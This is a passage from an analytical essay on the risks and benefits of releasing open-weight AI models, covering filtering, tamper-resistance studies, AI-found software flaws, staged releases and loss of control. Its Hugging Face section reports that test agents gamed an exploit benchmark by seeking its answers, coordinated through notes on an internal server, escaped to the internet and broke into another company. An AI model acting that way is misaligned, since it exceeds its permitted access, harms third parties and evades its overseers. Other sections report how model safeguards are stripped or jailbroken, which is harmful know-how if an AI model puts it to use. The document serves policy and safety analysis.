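Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information later. The filtered models answered questions well when given a summary of the relevant paper. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence in the study withstood the combination of fine-tuning and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model. This is true of an expert, but a novice may need the model to explain it. In the gpt-oss study, browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement in biology.

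Later studies have looked for stronger forms of data filtering, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They measured how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, it was less than 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the filtered model. When whole documents were filtered, it was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, though even the largest model was tiny by frontier standards.

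Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by making the model worse at medicine while it learned everything else. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that trained it to predict medical text less accurately. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model match an unfiltered one.

| Defence | Tokens needed, 113 million weights | Tokens needed, about 1 billion weights |
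| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the larger model, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20. But the attacker still needed only two million tokens, which is the length of fifteen or twenty novels and about 0.01% of the model's training data. The figure for document filtering is also far lower than the 300 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance study, probably in large part because the two studies used different endpoints. Glarou and Jaggi's endpoint was the point at which a model could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered one, and a model may learn the style of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about them.

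### Evidence against filtering

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources in gpt-oss's training data. It did not do this for its closed model o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests once OpenAI had removed their refusals. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that how well filtering works depends heavily on how a developer does it. Halving is a weak form of filtering, since a model can still learn a fact from the half that remains.

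In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo et al., 2026) posed a more serious challenge. The researchers altered the weights of two Deep Ignorance models, one filtered and one not, with a change that took little compute and left each model's behaviour intact. The filtered model then relearned the material about as well as the unfiltered one had. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it slower to learn than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original advantage may have had little to do with missing knowledge. Their attacks lasted only about 300 steps, so they don't show how the models would compare after 10,000, but they do show that slow relearning under one kind of attack does not guarantee tamper resistance.

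The evidence from specialised biology models is similar. The developers of Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences, left certain viruses out of its training data, but other researchers later restored part of the missing ability. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows attackers but doesn't stop them, and that coding agents are reducing the skill attackers need. CITP Blog's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that harmful knowledge may persist inside a filtered model. Filtering still looks worth doing because its drawbacks are small, but mainly to gain time.

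### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge a model has already acquired. It takes much less compute than retraining from scratch, but it has not resisted attacks well. In Glarou and Jaggi's larger model, adding unlearning to filtering increased the attacker's work by only about half. Rathi and Radford found their filtering ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method. The usual explanation is that later training mostly changes whether a model uses its knowledge and leaves much of that knowledge in place.

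Tamper-resistant training aims to make an attacker's fine-tuning fail. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen such defences and found two strategies. Some defences try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to wreck its general abilities in the process, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model.

The researchers applied six of the defences to four open-weight models, then trained the models on harmful examples for longer than most evaluations do. All 72 runs ended with a model more harmful than at release. On Llama 3.1, at the fastest training rate, the defended models finished almost as harmful as an undefended one. A defence called VAA was a partial exception, keeping harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models. In some other runs, the attacker succeeded only by damaging the model's general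 abilities, which counts as a partial success for the defence. The difficulty is that the developer must choose its defence before release, while the attacker can decide afterwards how long to train.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes that the provider lock a small, safety-critical part of the model and leave the rest open to fine-tuning. The proposal does not cover attackers who bypass or replace the locked part, on the grounds that this requires far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. If the lock depends on the provider's continued control, the model is no longer fully open-weight.

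### Losing safeguards by accident

Safeguards can also disappear without an attack. A hospital might fine-tune an open model on its own documents to improve summaries and unknowingly weaken the model's refusals. Concordia AI and Z.ai list this among the accident risks of open weights, because common, harmless training data can have this effect.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the safeguards by fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the fine-tuning didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics. This result is the strongest case for filtering, since Wikipedia articles on other subjects don't contain the missing biology. The argument also doesn't depend on how determined an attacker is.

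Fine-tuning can create new weaknesses even when its purpose is safety. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examines a model fine-tuned to recognise security threats. The model became better at the cases in its training data, but also easier to evade in ways that standard tests did not detect. The paper recommends running the original and fine-tuned models on the same inputs, finding where their answers differ most, and testing those areas with altered inputs. A business that fine-tunes an open model should also repeat the refusal tests, because the original developer can't do so for it.

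### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, such as much of dangerous biology. A model that was never trained on descriptions of a specialised laboratory technique is unlikely to infer it from general text, and most users will never need it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is much less effective against broad tendencies, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests, because a model doesn't need precise facts for those.

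Hacking depends heavily on skills that developers want their models to have. A model that can find flaws in software to fix them can usually help an attacker exploit them too. The gpt-oss results also suggest that general competence matters more than specialist knowledge, since most of the failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. To filter out the ability to hack, a developer might have to remove so much material about programming that the model would program poorly. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence. Until someone shows that it can, developers of open models have few lasting safeguards against hacking other than limiting the model's general ability or withholding the weights.

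### When safeguards on closed models fail

Closed models are not secure either. Rathi and Radford note that attackers can find ways past even the filters around hosted models with few resources. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, its experts could sometimes weaken refusals by making a request sound harmless. In one test of a sensitive design task, the model refused fully or partly 23% of the time, but it typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway. OpenAI had switched off its biology filter for these tests, so the results show how well the model's own refusals work, not what an ordinary customer could get.

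The main advantage of a closed model is that its provider can respond to problems found after release. The provider can block a method of getting past the safeguards, ban the accounts that used it, or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, and the change reaches every user of its service. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers find a new way past the safeguards every eight weeks. If the provider takes two weeks to close each one, attackers have access about a quarter of the time. If it takes eight weeks, they always have access, and the closed model is little safer in this respect than an open one without refusals.

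This advantage therefore depends on how quickly the provider notices a failure and whether it acts. The provider also can't take back an answer that an attacker has already saved.

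## Estimating what defenders gain

To estimate the net harm from releasing a model's weights, we have to subtract the attacks that defenders prevent with the same weights. Security engineers debated a similar question long before AI: whether publishing a program's source code helps the people who fix it more than the people who attack it. The computer scientist Ross Anderson (2005) argued in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that in an ideal world, publishing the code makes no difference.

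### Anderson's reliability model

A large program tends to run without failing for about as long as people have spent testing it. If engineers want only one failure per 100,000 hours, they need at least 100,000 hours of tests. In Anderson's model, each flaw has its own rate of turning up, Eᵢ, and the chance that it is still hidden after t hours of testing is e^(−Eᵢt). Testers hit the obvious flaws within minutes and the obscure ones only after months. When Anderson adds up the flaws that remain, the total falls slowly:

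failure rate ≈ K / t

K depends on the quality of the original code. If "failure" means finding a flaw that lets someone in, the formula also gives an attacker's success rate.

Suppose a company hides its source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is three to five in mature software. Take λ = 5, K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing. If the testers had the code but the attacker doesn't, the attacker needs about 50,000 hours to find a way in, instead of 10,000. But if the testers also worked without the code, their 10,000 hours removed only as many flaws as 2,000 hours with the code would have. The attacker then searches a buggier program at a fifth of the speed and needs 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 hours, the same as if everyone had the code.

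The result assumes that the program has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson did not think real software meets these conditions. He wanted people to use the theorem to look for the departures from them that determine the outcome in a particular case.

Attackers may search harder than defenders. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. Large numbers of rare flaws also favour attackers. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which turns up once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours, but a defender who searches for a million hours has roughly a 0.1% chance of having found that flaw.

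The person who finds a flaw often can't fix it. IBM used to fix a flaw in its mainframe software only after customers had reported it eight times. Anderson's team warned one company about a flaw, and the company spent its whole grace period arguing over which department was to blame.

Fixes also take time to reach users. Customers put off updates that might break something, and when Anderson wrote, most network attacks used flaws that already had fixes.

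### Applying the model to open weights

Anderson was writing about opening the software under attack, whereas publishing a model's weights opens a tool that people use on other software. His algebra still applies if λ stands for the speed-up the tool provides. Suppose a model helps people find flaws five times faster. If both sides have always had it, the factor cancels as before. If only defenders have always had it, breaking in takes five times as long, and if only attackers have it, breaking in takes a fifth of the time.

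The period just after a release is different, because defenders did all their earlier testing at the old speed. In the example, attackers can now find a way in after 2,000 hours instead of 10,000. To restore the old level of safety, defenders need another 8,000 hours with the same tool, which brings their total to the equivalent of 50,000 hours of old-style testing (10,000 + 5 × 8,000). A hundred copies of the model could do that in 80 hours, if defenders can pay for the copies and repair the flaws they find.

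According to The Decoder, AISI sees the capability lag as a head start for defenders, because those with access to the strongest closed models can prepare before similar abilities become freely available.

### Who searches harder

Mozilla's Firefox browser is one of the best-documented cases. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws, and that an early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 more. Mozilla argues that making flaws easier to find helps defenders in the long run, because attackers had an advantage when flaws took experts months to find, and that advantage shrinks when a machine can find the same flaws for everyone.

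About half a year later, however, in November 2026, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may be in new code. The long tail in Anderson's model would also produce this pattern, because each better tool would find flaws that the last one missed.

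Epoch AI counted around 1,550 serious flaws that 21 major organisations disclosed in June 2026, and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490. Part of the rise probably comes from more people looking for flaws. The count also covers only disclosed flaws, and nobody has a matching count of those that attackers found and kept. The figures therefore show that defenders are searching harder, but not that they are ahead of attackers.

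Much of the documented searching for software flaws used closed models. According to Axios, Z.ai says its open GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity, and has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

Finding flaws faster helps only if someone can keep up with the repairs. While Anthropic's researchers were checking and reporting their first Firefox flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Maintainers also spend time and money answering false reports from AI. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes a rapid improvement to better models and better ways of filtering their output. A volunteer who maintains a small program alone may still fall behind, even with the same model as Mozilla.

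### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest.

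OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents looked for ways around them. They left one another notes on an internal server meant for distributing software packages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were from the unsolved group. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. The agents overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had identified, and resumed testing on 7 July.

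From 8 July the agents used a different flaw to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and they found its users' login credentials in public places. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator access to part of its systems.

Hugging Face detected the attack with an alert system that uses AI to separate real signals from daily noise. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company still did not know who the attacker was.

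To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to frontier models hosted by other companies, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log contained many real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left its systems.

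A fuller reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to steal the test's solutions instead of solving the test themselves. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, after an alert about activity on its own systems, and announced the link the next day.

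### How much the open model mattered

The incident is good evidence that filters on hosted models can block a defender's work in an emergency, but weaker evidence that defenders need open weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for the analysis, but it did not name the model behind the alert that revealed the intruders or compare GLM-5.2 with a closed model running without filters.

OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the break-in (OpenAI, 2026). If Hugging Face had joined earlier, a hosted model might have analysed the logs just as well. But Hugging Face would still have had to send credentials and attack data to an outside provider, and it would have needed approval before it knew it was under attack. A small firm is unlikely to apply to such a programme before its first serious break-in.

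The attacking models were closed, so the incident also can't show what criminals would do with open weights. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour. Criminals with an equally capable open model wouldn't face those safeguards, but according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), no open-weight model had reached that level in July.

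That article concludes that restricted access has probably made the strongest models good for security so far, because defenders have used them to find and repair flaws. But the programmer Simon Willison considers the same incident the strongest case yet that unequal access makes software harder to secure. Both may be right about different defenders, since Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview through its work with Anthropic, while Hugging Face ran into the same filters as ordinary customers.

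Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it has an incentive to publicize this experience. But it also wrote that the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. Trusted access does not replace that preparation if the logs contain secrets a company cannot share.

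### How quickly fixes become attacks

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Schneier (2026) agrees with Mozilla that AI favours defenders, but only if they can repair flaws and get the repairs to users quickly. A published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, so users are exposed from its publication until they install it, a period called the "patch gap".

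Attackers used to need much of that time to write an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. They then tested whether Anthropic's models could turn recent fixes into working attacks. Mythos Preview did so for eight of 18 Firefox fixes, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a public model tested with its safeguards off, did so for two. The median fix had taken 19 days to appear in a Firefox release.

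On Windows, Mythos Preview turned eight of 21 fixes into attacks that gave a low-privilege user full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated exploitation of one of the underlying flaws "unlikely". Even with Microsoft's relatively fast update service, a fix typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's devices, and a restart isn't forced until day 11.

The Firefox test covered only the part of the browser that runs code in web pages, so an attacker would still have had to get past other protections. By October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could attack the whole browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model built attacks that could read files on a user's computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell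 macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the attacks worked against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, and the model needed no help after an opening instruction.

Each attack on Firefox took between 12 and 48 hours to build, according to the Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Each relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model found again every time. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. Either faster updates or earlier discovery of that flaw should therefore have stopped the attacks. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, but people with an out-of-date Chrome are still at risk. Kumari reported that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an attack from two known Chrome flaws for $20.40.

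The cost in exposed time is easy to calculate:

exposed time = time for the fix to reach users − time to build an attack

| Fix reaches users after | Attack takes 30 days | Attack takes 48 hours | Attack takes 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 days | None | 17 days | 18.5 days |
| 7 days | None | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 1 day | None | None | 12 hours |

Most of the added exposure comes from the time needed to build an attack falling from a month to two days. Once a public model can build one in two days, a faster model can add at most two more days of exposure per fix. A software company that cuts its delivery time from 19 days to seven removes 12 days of exposure. This calculation covers only speed. A better model might also build attacks from the ten Firefox fixes on which Mythos Preview failed, or against an up-to-date Chrome.

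Mozilla has already moved its small updates from a roughly monthly schedule to a weekly one. But releasing updates more often doesn't shorten every delay. Users still have to restart their browsers, and a hospital may have to test an update before installing it on machines that patients depend on.

### Setting the gain against the harm

In the earlier invented example, releasing an open-weight model added 10 ransom attacks a month for five months, or 50 in all. The corresponding net figure is:

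net added attacks = added attacks − (attacks prevented per month × months of protection)

Suppose defenders who use the same weights could prevent 15 attacks a month, but their fixes take two months to reach small firms. Over the remaining three of the five months, they would prevent 15 × 3 = 45 attacks, so the release would add only five attacks on net.

That figure overstates the release's benefit if defenders already had other tools. If hosted models and trusted access would have prevented five of the 15 attacks a month anyway, the release prevents 10 a month, or 30 in all, and the net harm rises to 20 attacks. If fixes also reached firms in two weeks instead of two months, the release would prevent 10 × 4.5 = 45 attacks, and the net harm would fall back to five.

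Even if the net effect on harm is small, firms that update promptly may become safer than before the release, while firms that can't update suffer most of the added attacks. Anderson discusses an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that publishing a fix may do net harm if a program has so many independent flaws that removing one barely improves it, because the fix makes it much easier to attack everyone who hasn't installed it. AI strengthens this argument by making it easier to work out attacks from fixes, but weakens it if models can find a large share of the remaining flaws.

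### Why biology is different

Software defenders benefit from wide access because there are so many of them. Every hospital, school and small business runs its own mixture of programs, and no vetting scheme is likely to reach them all. A defender who finds a flaw in a shared program can also help protect its other users. Mozilla, for example, can send one fix to some 200 million Firefox users at little extra cost.

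Defence against biological weapons works differently at almost every step.

| | Self-updating software | Machines that are hard to update | Infectious disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a newly found weakness allows | A repair to the program | A repair, if the maker still supports the machine | Research on a vaccine or treatment, but no repair to the human body |
| Time until people are protected | Days or weeks | Months or years, sometimes never | Usually years |
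| Who most needs a capable model | Anyone who writes or runs software | Manufacturers and operators | Research laboratories, health agencies and drug makers |

Faster design alone does little to shorten the wait for a vaccine. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020. The United States authorised it only in December, after trials on tens of thousands of people, and manufacturing and delivery took longer still. An attacker who uses AI to design something harmful does not have to run safety trials or make enough for a whole population.

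AI can help biological defenders notice outbreaks, design tests and find drugs. But relatively few institutions do most of this work, so a trusted access programme could plausibly reach many of those that need dangerous knowledge. Leaving that knowledge out of an open-weight model would therefore hinder defenders little.

Biological attackers also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which may keep the added risk of an open model low for now. Some defences, such as masks and better ventilation, work without anyone knowing which germ is coming. Neither point makes wide access to dangerous biological knowledge much more useful to defenders.

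The line between the two fields is not exact. Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance periods or software that only the manufacturer can change. An open model might help someone find a flaw in an insulin pump within a day, while patients wait a year for the repair. During that wait, the balance between attack and defence is more like that of a disease without a vaccine than that of a browser.

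## Choosing how to release a model

A developer can decide who gets a dangerous model first and how long everyone else waits, even though it can't make hospitals install updates faster. There are several options between keeping a model secret and publishing its weights, and most of them let the developer correct a mistake.

### Six ways to release a model

The options below run from the most control to the least.

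| Release | What the developer can still undo | What speaks for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | Almost everything, unless someone steals the weights | Time to test the model and repair it |
| Vetted users only | Any user's access to the hosted model | Defenders can prepare before attackers have the model |
| Public API | Accounts, filters and the model itself | Wide use under the developer's monitoring |
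| API first, weights later | The same, until the weights come out | Real use reveals problems before the irreversible step |
| Weights under a conditional licence | Only the legal right to use the model | Can bind large companies that are easy to identify |
| Free download | Nothing | Anyone can study the model, adapt it and run it privately |

A developer can always move down this table, but it can't move back up from the last two rows. If it starts too cautiously, it can widen access a month later, but the defenders it left out have to wait until then.

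Internal use is riskier than its place in the table suggests. An internal OpenAI research model, unavailable to customers, carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

"Vetted users" covers two arrangements. If partners use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off a partner that misbehaves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also lists controlled downloads for approved users. After a download, each partner has a copy that the developer can't delete.

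A developer can also offer one model at two levels of access. According to The Standard, Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of its Fable 5 model without the safeguards against hacking, only to vetted organisations.

Licences do little to restrain people already breaking the law. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models. People allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway.

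### Green, yellow and red zones

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, and Z.ai published their framework in 2026 to help developers choose among these options. It has four factors:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight. A downloaded model can end up in a hospital, a bank or a hobby project.
- Threat source: whoever or whatever could set off the harm. This includes criminals, but also human error, flawed training data and a model that pursues aims of its own.
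- Enabling capability: the most that a well-resourced team could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. It is higher, for example, if companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are ordering.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds the society's resilience, so a release that was too dangerous one year could be acceptable the next. Concordia AI and Z.ai ask for one overall judgement of the factors, without scores or weights, and that judgement puts the model in a zone.

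| Zone | Condition | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have altered | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Restrict or stage the release, for instance through an API or access for vetted researchers |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for hacking or biological weapons | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

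The green zone is harder to reach than it looks. Fine-tuning removes most safeguards, so a model qualifies only if it would be acceptable without them. Few people know how to remove safeguards, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result for everyone else.

During a staged release in the yellow zone, the developer can fix flaws it discovers, but the model's dangerous abilities will probably be much the same at the end as at the start. For the weights to become safe to publish, most of the improvement has to come from defenders repairing their systems, so a staged release without a plan for those repairs only postpones the harm.

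Resilience is the hardest factor to apply because it differs between countries, while published weights reach all of them at once, including those where hospitals run ten-year-old software. A developer that judges by its own country's defences will underestimate the harm in countries with weaker defences.

Two developers could also put the same model in different zones. Concordia AI and Z.ai accept this because people differ in how much risk they tolerate. Özcan and colleagues see it as a basic failing of the present system, in which one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

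### Leaving out loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. Concordia AI and Z.ai leave it out of their risk analysis because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse, but they say they will add it if such evidence appears. However, the red lines they adopt from an earlier framework include loss of control, so a model that crossed that line would still be in the red zone.

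The argument for releasing open weights has some merit. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test and attacked Hugging Face ran on closed models. Open weights also let outside researchers look inside a model for signs of deception.

But a release can make loss of control harder to stop without making it more likely to begin. OpenAI could shut down its own agents, but nobody could shut down an open model running on thousands of privately owned machines. Concordia AI and Z.ai treat this irreversibility as a reason for extra caution about misuse, but give no reason why it should count for less for loss of control. Waiting for evidence is also risky when the evidence might come from a model that is already public. The omission therefore looks like a mistake, although the red line limits the damage.

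### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included twelve major technology companies, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the company restricted the model because no company, Anthropic included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model.

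Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Mozilla was not a Glasswing member and received the model through its existing work with Anthropic, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026). Mozilla's figures are more informative than Anthropic's totals because they separate the flaws by severity. Of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, but not necessarily that an attacker could use it to take over the browser.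 Mozilla doesn't build an attack to check each flaw, and an attacker usually has to combine several to get through Firefox's layers of protection.

In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. One of the flaws was 20 years old.

Mozilla's engineers built a system that assigns each copy of a model one file to search for flaws. The model must write and run a test that triggers the suspected flaw, which weeds out most false reports. The system also removes duplicates and passes the remaining reports to engineers. Mozilla developed the system with Opus 4.6, a model that any customer could use, and switched to the stronger Mythos Preview after getting access to it.

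For this reason, the rise from 22 flaws with Opus 4.6 to 271 with Mythos Preview overstates the difference between the models. Anthropic's own staff found the first 22 in a two-week search (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). By the time of the second search, Mozilla had better tools as well as a better model.

Repairs were slower in the more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic also scanned with Mythos Preview. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust results it wouldn't publish in detail. Anthropic had already answered part of this by saying that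 most reports were still within the 90 days maintainers usually get before details become public, and that its count probably missed some patches. It also conceded that maintainers are overloaded.

Over three weeks that spring, companies used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they worked faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. Many projects would probably have benefited more from extra people to fix flaws than from a stronger model to find them.

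### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The model's testers came from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and from security firms including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

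Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.ai, and the framework cites this release as an example of good practice, so neither Wagner's comment nor the framework is a neutral assessment of the release.

The weights came out on 25 August according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, or on 28 August according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so their release was delayed by 11 to 14 days. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that paying customers could already use the model through Z.ai's coding products and API. Z.ai could at least monitor these customers and close their accounts.

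The licence lets almost anyone use, alter and sell the model. Its one unusual condition applies to companies that sell access to models and, together with their affiliates, earn more than $10 billion a year. They must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use of the model, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that build the model into a finished product are exempt.

This condition might do some good, because a large cloud company can filter requests for many customers at once. But it doesn't stop criminals who run the model on their own hardware, and it gives Z.ai some power over much larger competitors. It also doesn't apply to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a standard licence. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times, according to noze. Flash is also the version that built the low-cost attack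 on Chrome.

Z.ai had said that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive hacking functions. It can enforce that rule on its own servers, but Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people use or modify the model once the weights were public.

It is hard to tell how much the two weeks improved the model's own safeguards, and Cornelißen thinks outsiders can't judge. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but anyone with the model's weights can repeat the test.

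The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has pointed out that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker ran on private machines.

The delay also held back less than it seemed to, because GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and all its gains came from further training. The GLM-5.2 weights had been public since June, so another well-equipped team could have tried to train similar skills into them.

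| | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First outside users | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more invited in June | Chinese universities and security firms, and customers of the hosted model |
| Time until anyone could download the weights | Anthropic has not published them | 11 to 14 days |
| Flaws found | More than 10,000 of high or critical severity, in partners' software | 2,436 in 269 projects, of which 1,097 were medium to high severity |
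| Early progress on repairs | 75 of 530 serious open-source flaws patched by 22 May | 53 findings made public by the launch |
| Control the developer still has | It can end any partner's access | None over downloaded copies |

The counts of flaws aren't directly comparable, because the two companies used different severity grades and Z.ai's total comes from several GLM models.

### What a delay buys

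Suppose that defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. This half-life is an assumption for the example. The share of systems they protect during a delay is then:

share protected = 1 − ½^(days of delay ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of 30 days, a 14-day delay protects 1 − ½^(14/30), or about 28%, and a 180-day delay protects about 98%. If the GLM-5.3 weights really came out after 11 days, that delay protected about 22%.

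The result depends heavily on the half-life. On company computers that run Windows, a fix typically reaches 90% of devices in seven days, so the half-life is about two days. It appears to be much longer for the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. If maintainers had received those 530 reports about three weeks earlier on average, a repair rate of 14% implies a half-life of around 100 days, not counting the time users take to install the fixes.

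| Assumed half-life | 14-day delay | 140-day delay | 180-day delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 days | 28% | 96% | 98% |
| 100 days | 9% | 62% | 71% |

The 140-day column represents roughly the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of the GLM-5.3 weights. This is close to the head start that Glasswing's first partners had, and within the 4-to-7-month capability lag that AISI measured for earlier models. Waiting longer would have added little, since attackers could use GLM-5.3 by then.

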